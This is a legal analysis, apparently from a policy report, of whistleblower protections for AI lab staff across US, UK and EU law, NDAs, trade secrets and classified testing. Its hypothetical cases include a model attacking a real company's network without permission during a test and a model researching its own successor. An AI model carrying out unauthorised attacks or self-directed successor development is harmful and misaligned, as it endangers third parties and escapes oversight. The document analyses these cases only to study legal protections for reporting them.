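A worker who tells her employer doesn't have to meet any further conditions. If she goes to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body on an official list, she must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that body's responsibilities. The list includes the Information Commissioner for data protection, the Health and Safety Executive for dangers to the public from work, and Members of Parliament for any subject that the list covers.

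At the end of 2025, the list had no entry for advanced AI. It also did not include the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not regulate them. A researcher could argue that a dangerous test is a work-related risk to public safety and so falls under the Health and Safety Executive, but that body mainly deals with places like factories and building sites.

The Act protects disclosures to anyone else, including the press, only under stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. She must also meet one of these conditions:

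- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person;
- she reasonably believes that her employer would retaliate if she told it or a prescribed person;
- no prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that her employer would hide or destroy the evidence.

If the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious, she does not need to meet any of the conditions in this list.

Because the AI Security Institute is not on the official list, a researcher who takes her concerns there has to meet the same conditions as one who takes them to a newspaper. A tribunal would probably find it more reasonable to tell the institute, but her protection would depend on that judgment. The police are not on the list either, so the same conditions apply to someone who reports a crime to them.

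Dismissal is automatically unfair if the report was the only or main reason for it. This is harder to prove than SB 53's "contributing factor" standard. For lesser retaliation, such as a demotion, it is enough that the report materially influenced the employer's decision. Compensation has no upper limit. A dismissed employee can also ask a tribunal to continue her contract and pay until the case ends, but she must apply within seven days.

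Reform has so far focused on other problems. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made sexual harassment an explicit ground for a protected disclosure from April 2026. Private members' bills have repeatedly proposed an Office of the Whistleblower to set standards and protect whistleblowers, but none had become law by the end of 2025. The charity Protect, which advises whistleblowers, wants the law to cover more kinds of worker and to require employers to investigate reports. Closing the gap for AI would be easier, because a minister can add a body to the official list without a new Act of Parliament.

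### Tests A, B and C in Europe

Suppose that employees in the company's Dublin and London offices learn about the three tests in California. For the table, suppose also that they have reasonable grounds for their beliefs and report to a permitted recipient.

| Test | EU Directive and AI Act | UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| A: attack on a real company's network without permission | Uncertain, but some national laws clearly cover it | Protected |
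| B: unreleased model on servers that the framework rules out | Probably protected | Protected |
| C: model does the research to build its successor | Usually not protected, but some national laws may cover it | Protected if she reasonably believes that it is likely to endanger someone |

The Directive does not cover ordinary crimes such as hacking, so to report Test A under it, the employee would have to connect the attack to EU law. She might argue that the company had failed in its duty under the AI Act to reduce serious risks from its models, or that the model had copied personal data. Some national laws do not require this connection. Germany's statute covers criminal offences in general, and Ireland's covers offences committed abroad, so the Dublin employee has a simple case.

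Koivula and Koch give weak security as their example of an AI Act violation that an employee could safely report, which helps with Test B. But the company has not released the model, and Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes testing before a model reaches the market. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether protection extends to risks from purely internal use. The employee can answer that she only needs reasonable grounds to believe the Directive applies. A court is unlikely to call her reading unreasonable when specialists cannot agree on the scope of the Act.

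British law covers Test B more easily, because a "legal obligation" can arise under the law of any country. SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so the London employee can report a breach of Californian law and be protected in Britain. Irish law has the same rule.

For Test C, an employee who relies on the Directive has to identify a breach, such as a failure to assess the risk of losing control of the model. French law also covers threats to the public interest, and Irish and British law cover dangers to any individual's health or safety. None of these laws has a casualty threshold like SB 53's. The main obstacle in Britain is the word "likely", which an appeal tribunal has interpreted as more probable than not. An employee who thinks the project has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe could fall short of that standard. She would have a stronger case if she argued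 that the company is already endangering people by continuing without precautions.

### Public disclosure in Europe and the United States

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies list who may receive a report, and courts apply the lists strictly. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in Boeing's financial controls. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them, because the press was not on its list.

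In *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice protects public disclosure of grave dangers, but advise American legislators against protecting it because this would be "unprecedented in the US". That is too strong, because many federal employees can already make protected disclosures to the press if no statute or secrecy order forbids it. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off certain long-distance flights. Legislators would be extending an existing form of protection to employees of private companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, has proposed an emergency exception for the AWPA.

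European law does not protect a warning whatever channel it comes through, although Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that the law should. The Directive protects a disclosure only if the person reasonably believes it is necessary to reveal the breach. This limit is justified where a test has produced instructions for a weapon. A researcher could tell a newspaper that the company had run a virology test on an unsecured server, but she would rarely need to publish the model's answers.

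Europeans may also have a right to speak to the press under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK as well. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an accounting firm's employee whom Luxembourg had fined for giving a journalist confidential tax documents. The court weighed the public interest in the documents against the harm to the firm. A researcher cannot easily predict how a court would weigh the two in her case, so the Directive's conditions are a safer guide.

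Those conditions can still make the Dublin employee wait a long time. If she reports Test B to an Irish authority and it does nothing, the law normally protects her for going to a newspaper only after about three months, and the unprotected model may stay where it is in the meantime. If her colleague in San Francisco reports the same test to California's attorney general and gets no answer, neither of the state's whistleblower statutes will protect him for telling the press, however long he waits.

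## Can a confidentiality agreement or a trade-secret claim stop a report?

An AI company usually cannot use a contract or a trade-secret claim to stop an employee from confidentially reporting a crime to a US authority. It has a stronger case against someone who reports something dangerous but legal, writes to a foreign regulator, or copies files as proof. Lab employees commonly sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing confidential information. Some have also signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism even when it is based entirely on public facts.

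### The OpenAI agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. In at least two cases, employees had seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer.

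Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement, with nearly $2 million at stake, because he valued his "freedom to speak up", according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. People who did sign could not explain their silence, so outsiders could not tell a satisfied former employee from one who had given up the right to complain.

After Vox published the story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported, citing leaked papers, that he and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk.

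On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed exit papers. It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from future exit papers and to release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", NBC Los Angeles reported. Someone whose agreement also stopped OpenAI from criticising them could therefore still be bound. According to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI released a majority of past employees.

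OpenAI backed down because of bad publicity, not a court ruling, so the episode set no precedent that would stop another company from trying the same thing. LawAI points out that American law still lets adults sign away most of their rights, unless the contract violates an important public policy.

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter. Six, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously. The signers wanted companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and use such a process first, but they wanted to remain free to go to the public until it existed.

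One signatory, William Saunders, explains the limits of this demand in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* by separating trade secrets, which would help another company copy a system, from everything else a company keeps private. For example, if managers say in a meeting that they don't care whether their model makes fair decisions, the remark is confidential, but it wouldn't help a rival copy the system. NDAs often cover both kinds of information with the same wording.

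In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported. They alleged that OpenAI made employees get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up the rewards that the government pays to whistleblowers. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar reports to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

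Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the AWPA, asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and how often the company had agreed (Grassley, 2024). The SEC complaint was still unresolved in June 2025, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025).

### What the labs' policies allow now

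OpenAI now tells its staff that they may report to an outside authority without notifying the company first. Its policy, adopted in January (OpenAI, 2026), lists the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline among the permitted recipients and forbids retaliation for good-faith reports. Wilson and colleagues had objected that OpenAI's earlier assurances were unclear on retaliation and apparently did not mention Congress, and the policy addresses both points. Staff may also raise breaches of the company's own safety framework internally, which would cover Test B.

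The confidentiality agreements still bind current and former employees. When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it said it still prohibits revealing trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures, and gave national security as a reason. An employee still has to work out whether the law protects her disclosure. But if OpenAI sued her over a report that its policy invited, she could argue that the company had consented to the report.

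Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. It said in 2024 that it had stopped using them routinely and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. In a November 2025 survey, Anthropic and xAI said they had whistleblowing policies but kept them private (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Anthropic published a policy the next month. It covers suspected breaches of Anthropic's safety framework but not other misconduct or violations of law, according to AIWI (2025).

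Of the six developers that AIWI's *AI Companies* tracks, four (Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI) had no public whistleblowing policy at the end of 2025. AIWI argues that publishing these policies does a company no harm because they describe procedures and contain no trade secrets. If they were published, job applicants could at least compare them before signing an NDA.

Equity can discourage criticism even without a contract clause, because shareholders lose money if the company's value falls. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction. He had worked there for four months, and employees' first shares vest after six. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

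### When an NDA is unenforceable

American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that would hide a crime from the authorities, on the grounds that it is contrary to public policy. An employee who tells the FBI about Test A should have little to fear from her NDA. If she reports something dangerous but legal, the court has to weigh the public's interest in knowing against the company's interest in secrecy, and she can't be sure of the result.

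SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can penalise a company for an agreement's wording alone. In the first such case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without permission, although the SEC knew of nobody the form had stopped from reporting.

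The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower rewards. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million the same year. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. An NDA could comply with the rule by including a single sentence that exempts the SEC, and still forbid a researcher from reporting Test B to California's attorney general.

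Employees cannot waive their Sarbanes-Oxley rights by contract, and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) would add a similar rule for AI. British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. California's section 1102.5 forbids a "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting, but LawAI doubts that this wording covers an NDA negotiated with one person. SB 53 removes that doubt for covered employees because it also names contracts. An infrastructure engineer whom SB 53 doesn't cover and who has an individually negotiated NDA might have to rely on public policy, which would probably protect a report of a crime.

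### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

A confidentiality clause can deter a report even if it never reaches a court. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous AI employee who knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached the confidentiality agreements. One employee's belief doesn't show how common this mistake is, but it is easy to make, because an NDA may forbid disclosure to "any third party" on its first page and put the exception for regulators in an appendix, or omit it.

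Even an employee who knows the law has reason to hesitate. A court would decide whether a doubtful clause is enforceable only after the company had sued her, and she might spend more on lawyers than she could afford. The company risks far less by including the clause. LawAI adds that some companies deter whistleblowers unintentionally by writing very broad NDAs out of caution.

Banning confidentiality clauses that block reports does more than declaring them void. Under a ban like SEC Rule 21F-17, which Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy in the AWPA, a regulator can act against the contract itself before anyone has to test it.

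### Immunity for revealing trade secrets

A company can sue over a trade secret even if its NDA is void. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. At an AI lab this can include model weights, training methods and the design of a test.

Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given whistleblowers immunity from such claims under certain conditions. As GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets out, the disclosure must be:

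- in confidence;
- to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney; and
- solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law.

A separate provision covers documents that someone files with a court under seal.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or posts on social media. A lawyer is the safest person to ask first, because the immunity covers an employee who shows her lawyer the evidence while they are still investigating whether the company broke the law. In the first case to grant immunity, in Pennsylvania in 2018, a dismissed manager had kept company secrets and passed some to her attorney during a discrimination lawsuit. The court held that the statute protected this, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity granted for first time under Defend Trade Secrets Act*.

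Because of the word "solely," an employee who also uses the documents to bargain for a better severance payment may lose her immunity. She may also have to prove her purpose in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's employee carried boxes of documents out of the office and gave them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the company's lawsuit at the outset because there was no evidence yet about what the documents contained or how he meant to use them.

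The immunity applies to both state and federal trade-secret claims. Wallerstein and Stabile's *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* describes a court reading the statute the same way. The statute does not mention breach of contract, so a company could drop its trade-secret claim and sue over the NDA. The employee would then have to rely on public policy or one of the statutes that void such agreements.

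Any confidentiality agreement an employer signs with an employee or contractor has to mention the immunity or refer to a policy that does. A company that leaves this out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the Act. It can still sue for its ordinary losses, so the rule gives employers only a mild incentive to include the notice.

### Tests A, B and C

The employee who reports Test A has the simplest case, because attacking the logistics company's network is a suspected federal crime and an FBI agent is a federal official. She could give the agent logs that reveal how her employer's model plans an attack, as long as she did so in confidence and only to report the suspected crime.

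For Test B she suspects a violation of SB 53, so a confidential report to California's attorney general also qualifies. The company might answer that it never broke its framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that SB 53 leaves it unclear what counts as a violation. Most of the twelve company frameworks they assessed used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. Test B avoids this problem because the company promised a specific list of staff and specific servers. The immunity requires only a suspected violation, so she does not lose it merely because a court later reads the framework differently.

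Test C falls outside the immunity because nobody suspects a violation of law. A covered employee who warns the attorney general of a catastrophic danger could therefore face a federal trade-secret lawsuit even if SB 53 protects them from dismissal, because California cannot grant immunity from a federal claim.

She could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, and that she had no valid duty to keep the information from the attorney general, because SB 53 forbids contracts that would impose one. The company would also struggle to show that a confidential letter to a public official had caused it any loss. Criminal charges are unlikely, because the main federal offence requires intent to economically benefit someone other than the trade secret's owner. But a court would have to decide these arguments, and an immunity would have removed most of the uncertainty.

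She might avoid the problem by leaving trade secrets out of her report. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a company's testing methods may be trade secrets while its results, such as a finding of serious risk, may not be. This distinction works well for a virology test but less well for Test C, because the result itself has commercial value. A rival that learned a model could build its successor would know where to invest.

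If she finds a related violation, such as the company failing to send the state a required risk assessment, the immunity becomes available again. She could then hand over only what helps prove that violation.

### Reports to the EU AI Office

The immunity does not cover an American employee who sends trade secrets to the EU AI Office, even if she reports a clear breach of the AI Act. The statute lists federal, state and local officials, which in a US law means American officials. It does not specify whose law the company must have broken, so she could reasonably show the evidence to an American lawyer and ask whether the company has violated European law. The lawyer could then help her write to the AI Office without including any trade secrets.

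OpenAI's employees may also have an argument based on the company's policy, which lets them report to any "governmental body charged with the enforcement of any laws", a description that fits the AI Office. However, the policy names EU authorities only in an appendix for staff in the EU, so OpenAI could argue that it did not intend to let employees in California report to them.

A colleague in Dublin has much stronger protection. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, courts must reject a company's claim against someone who revealed a secret to expose "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", if they acted to protect the general public interest. The exception doesn't limit who can receive the secret, and "misconduct" can include conduct that breaks no law. She could try to use it for Test C, but she would have to persuade a judge that continuing the project was misconduct, not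 just a decision she disagreed with.

For Tests A and B, the Whistleblower Directive may give her a simpler defence. If her report meets that Directive's conditions, she may lawfully reveal a trade secret in it as long as she has reasonable grounds to believe that doing so is necessary. She doesn't have to prove a public-spirited motive. The authority that receives the secret may use it only to follow up the report. None of this would help the Californian, because an American court hearing an American trade-secret claim would apply American law.

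### Copying files as proof

Telling an official about a document is safer than taking it. The federal immunity protects "the disclosure of a trade secret", and the law firm Pepper Hamilton (2019) asked whether it also covers acquiring one. The Act expressly does not protect breaking into systems to get material. Under OpenAI's policy, taking documents outside its computer systems counts as theft "unless protected by law", so an employee has to judge for herself whether the law protects her.

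Courts look closely at how much material a whistleblower took. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied almost eleven gigabytes of her employer's files. The federal appeals court that covers California held her liable for breaching her confidentiality agreement. It left open whether public policy might excuse a whistleblower's breach, but said she would need to show why she reasonably had to take those particular documents.

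A later case in California went better for the employee. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a bank then called BofI, copied records and reported suspected wrongdoing to regulators. The bank sued him. In 2017 a federal judge let him argue that public policy protected him, and in 2022, after about seven years of litigation, a jury awarded him $1.5 million for retaliation.

How a researcher gets the files also matters. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to open a file does not commit a federal computer crime by opening it for a bad reason. An evaluator who reads her own team's results therefore faces less legal risk under that law than an engineer who borrows a colleague's password. California's computer-crime law is broader and also forbids copying data without permission.

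European law is more protective. The Whistleblower Directive protects a person who copies documents she may lawfully read, or takes them off the premises, even if her contract forbids it. The protection does not apply if she commits a separate crime, such as hacking, to get them.

Prompts and model outputs carry a risk that ordinary business records do not. If an employee copies answers about making a virus from Test B to her own laptop, she moves dangerous material to a less secure computer, which is much the same thing she is reporting. She can instead write down the date, the server name, the model version and where the company keeps the logs. An investigator can then demand the prompts and outputs. The company might delete the logs first, so she has a reason to report quickly and ask the authority to order the company to preserve them.

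### The case for secrecy, and whether a confidential channel answers it

AI companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. A rival with stolen weights would save the cost of training a model, and a training method can fit in a short message. LawAI argues that companies would invest less in research if competitors could get such secrets by hiring their staff. Leaked details of a dangerous capability could also help a criminal or a foreign government. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, support SB 53.

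There is little evidence that whistleblowers harm companies by revealing trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues found few such cases, and in those the secret was part of the wrongdoing. Their main example is Theranos, whose employees exposed a blood-testing technology that did not work. Wilson and colleagues advocate stronger protection, and cases from other industries may not predict what would happen with an AI model worth billions of dollars. Still, their examples do not support the idea that people use reports as a cover for theft.

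The usual proposal would protect only confidential reports to an official body, and only the detail they need. LawAI suggests a designated government office that can handle the information securely. Saunders would add an independent organisation that could announce it had received serious concerns about a company without revealing them.

For Tests A and B, this answers nearly all of the companies' objections. An employee can report Test A by identifying the target, the date and the lack of permission, and Test B by providing the name of a server and a page from the company's website. Neither report has to include a model's weights or any of its output, and an official who wanted more could ask for it.

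Test C is a hard case for the proposal. If an employee's letter says only that a model did surprisingly well at AI research, an official has nothing to act on, and the letter may not describe a "specific" danger. To judge the risk, the official would need to know what the model did, how much help it had and what the company plans to do next. A competitor would want some of that information too. The employee can reveal it safely only if the office can keep it confidential and the law protects her for disclosing it.

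Wilson and colleagues propose extending the federal immunity to confidential disclosures about significant risks to public welfare, even if no one has broken the law. The wording would need to be tighter, since almost any powerful model poses some risk to public welfare. Congress could borrow the "substantial and specific danger" standard from the AWPA and keep the existing limits on who may receive the information. Companies would have to trust the government with more of their secrets, but an employee could report Test C in enough detail to be useful without risking a lawsuit.

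## What if the test is classified or export-controlled?

A report that would otherwise be lawful can be a crime if it contains classified or export-controlled information. An employee who sends trade secrets to the FBI in confidence has federal immunity, but no similar immunity covers her if she sends classified information to an official who lacks the clearance to see it. She can also break export law by showing technical results to a foreign colleague in the same office.

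Three sets of rules matter here. Nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Ordinary classification applies only after a government official imposes it. Export controls apply when certain technical information reaches a foreign person.

### When a model answers a nuclear question

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of the material for them. This information is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as it exists, even if a company or a student worked it out without seeing any secret documents. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data probably includes a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb, even if the model only combined facts from public sources.

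The main precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a writer, had used interviews and public material to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government sued to stop a magazine from printing his article. It argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, which language models can also do easily. A federal judge temporarily banned publication. But the case offers only limited support, because the government dropped it after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the ban.

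Suppose an evaluator asks a model without safeguards about nuclear bomb design and gets an answer that looks right. The transcript may be classified, even if nobody on her team has a security clearance. Sharing it is a serious crime if she intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. A confidential report to the Energy Department, which decides what counts as Restricted Data, would hardly meet either condition.

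Sending the transcript to a newspaper might meet the "reason to believe" requirement. Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case seems to have inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information. Government contractors who knowingly disclose Restricted Data to an unauthorised person also commit a lesser offence, punishable by a fine, whatever their motive.

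The evaluator should therefore not email the transcript. Copying the model may be no safer. Zhang and Henderson think a model's weights could themselves be Restricted Data if the public could extract nuclear information from them. She can tell the Energy Department or the FBI when the test took place and where the company keeps the logs, so that investigators with the right clearance can collect them.

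The Act may also override state laws on nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson raised this concern about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It could also apply to SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with nuclear weapons. An employee in California would be safer if her report also identified a possible violation of federal law, which section 1102.5 covers.

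### When a colleague is a foreign national

US law treats the release of controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, give the example of an American tester in Washington who sends results to a British colleague in Palo Alto. Legally, the results have gone to Britain. (Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign for this purpose.)

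The Commerce Department controls information with both civilian and military uses, such as unpublished methods for producing ricin, the Nipah virus or the 1918 influenza virus. The State Department controls military technology, which can include methods for turning anthrax into a weapon. Neither department controls public information, but a company's confidential test results would not generally qualify as public. A model can also combine public facts into something new that falls under the controls.

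The Commerce Department allows companies to share some biological information without a licence with nationals of the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports. The State Department requires authorisation even for British, Canadian and Australian nationals. A first authorisation from either department can take a month or more, but labs often want to finish their tests within weeks. In October 2025, OpenAI complained to the White House about such "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

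A company that let a foreign evaluator read controlled results without the necessary authorisation may have broken federal law, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports this to a US authority.

But the employee's own report can break the same rules. The head of safety, the person who runs the internal reporting channel or the lawyer she consults may be a foreign national. A report to the EU AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute sends the information abroad. The Commerce Department has an exception for sharing with foreign governments that work with the United States or its allies on biodefence, but its conditions are specific, and her report may not meet them.

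She can avoid most of this risk by leaving out the technical content. The controls cover information needed to make or use a pathogen, toxin or weapon. She could tell a foreign colleague that a team had tested a model's knowledge of ricin on an unsecured server, as long as she did not include the model's answers.

Another Commerce rule forbids Americans from helping to develop biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that evaluators might fear prison for prompting a model to describe such work. They believe the rule should not apply to good-faith tests and want the government to confirm this. They also propose exemptions for approved organisations that test models with foreign specialists, subject to screening, record-keeping and audits. Until the government clarifies the rule, an employee could reasonably mistake a lawful test for a violation, and a law that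 requires only reasonable cause could still protect her report.

### How far government testing has spread

Under the general rules in Executive Order 13526, only an authorised official can classify test results, and only if the information belongs to the government, is under its control or comes from work done by or for it. A lab therefore cannot classify its own test by marking the results "secret". As labs do more of their testing with the government, more results can become eligible for classification.

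The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body within NIST that tests AI models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST did not say how many tests were classified.

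The government's earlier, similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, added a second programme. It orders several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The programme is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

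Officials finished the framework for this programme around August 1 and went over it with invited companies on August 4, but decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios learned some of the contents from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and does not clearly define a national security risk. During the 30-day review, companies would limit their own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and record in detail who used it.

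Those precautions make theft harder, but fewer employees would see what the model can do and be able to report it. A manager looking for the source of a report would also have a list of everyone who had used the model.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework and information about its legal basis and the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

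On October 30, the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that these include the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that argument.

### Reporting a breach of a secret rule

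The June order describes the benchmark, but not the framework, as classified. However, the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption that applies only to properly classified information. An employee whose manager has told her parts of the framework may therefore not know whether that information is a company secret or a government secret.

Suppose a researcher notices engineers running experiments on a model during its 30-day review. She suspects that this breaks the framework, which she has never been allowed to read. Her belief could still be reasonable if a manager had told staff in writing that nobody could use the model until the review ended. If she knew about the framework only from news reports, the company could argue that she was guessing.

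Even if the researcher were right, the engineers might not have broken any law, because the framework is voluntary. She would have a stronger case if the company had assured the government that nobody was using the model. Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime, and she could point investigators to the access logs.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that developers may be unable to tell in advance whether their model meets the classified threshold. A company could therefore run a hacking test on ordinary servers without realising that the NSA would consider the model covered.

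An employee who is not allowed to read the rule governing a test can describe what she saw to an official who is, and ask whether it was permitted. But her question may not be a protected disclosure if she has no clear reason to suspect a violation. Congress could fix this by protecting anyone who confidentially gives a cleared official facts they reasonably believe are relevant to a rule they cannot read.

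### Where classified evidence can go

An employee with classified evidence has to take it to someone who is cleared and authorized to receive it. She would usually go to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing in a federal department or agency. She would contact the Commerce Department's inspector general about a CAISI test, or the NSA's inspector general about work on the NSA's benchmark. She can ask how to deliver the evidence securely before she gives any details.

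The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 also provides a route to Congress for employees and contractors of intelligence agencies. It works in steps:

1. The employee takes an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in an intelligence activity, to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
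4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, she can contact the committees herself, but she must first notify the head of the agency and follow instructions on doing so securely.

A disagreement about public policy does not count as an urgent concern. Someone who reported Test C, in which a model did the research to build its successor, might be told that she merely disagreed with a decision to continue.

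The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid retaliation, despite its name. President Obama banned retaliation against intelligence employees in 2012 through Presidential Policy Directive 19, which also barred agencies from revoking a clearance as punishment. Congress wrote similar protections into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors' employees in 2018.

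A lab researcher who works under an NSA contract is protected if she lawfully reports to an inspector general or an intelligence committee. She must reasonably believe that her information shows a violation of federal law, a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", or certain other kinds of wrongdoing. The protection also covers subcontractors' staff.

CAISI is not an intelligence agency, and a lab that lets it test a model without being paid may not count as a contractor. The lab's employees might then have to rely on state law, which gives them little guidance on handling classified evidence.

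CAISI's own testers have the stronger protections of federal employees. They can take classified evidence to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases. They can also take some of it to Congress, but the provision protecting those disclosures excludes information classified by an intelligence agency, so it probably wouldn't cover the NSA's benchmark.

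Federal testers may soon have to sign more confidentiality agreements. The Trump administration is considering drastically expanding the use of these agreements in government agencies, according to Wagner (2026) in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*. Virginia Democrats introduced the bill in response.

Anyone who takes classified evidence to the press has little legal defence. Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in prison in 2018 for sending a news site a classified report on Russian election hacking. US espionage law has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. In Britain, a disclosure that breaks the Official Secrets Act loses whistleblower protection.

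### Losing a clearance

Someone who works on a classified project usually cannot keep that job without a clearance. If the government revokes a researcher's clearance after she reports a test, the lab can say, perhaps truthfully, that it had to replace her.

The law forbids revoking a researcher's security clearance in retaliation for reporting, but she must first challenge the revocation within the agency that made it. She can then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case. Compensation can include back pay and up to $300,000 in damages. However, the intelligence whistleblower statutes do not let her sue for retaliation, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that an employment board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Courts have generally declined to review those reasons too. A manager could also take her off the project without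 formally revoking her clearance, which would leave her with less to challenge.

Section 4712, the general law that protects federal contractors' employees, offers a much better remedy. If the agency denies an employee's complaint or fails to act on it within 210 days, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. But the section does not apply to intelligence agencies. It also excludes reports that relate to an intelligence agency's activities and reports based on something a contractor's employee discovered while working for such an agency. The parallel law for defence contractors has the same exclusions.

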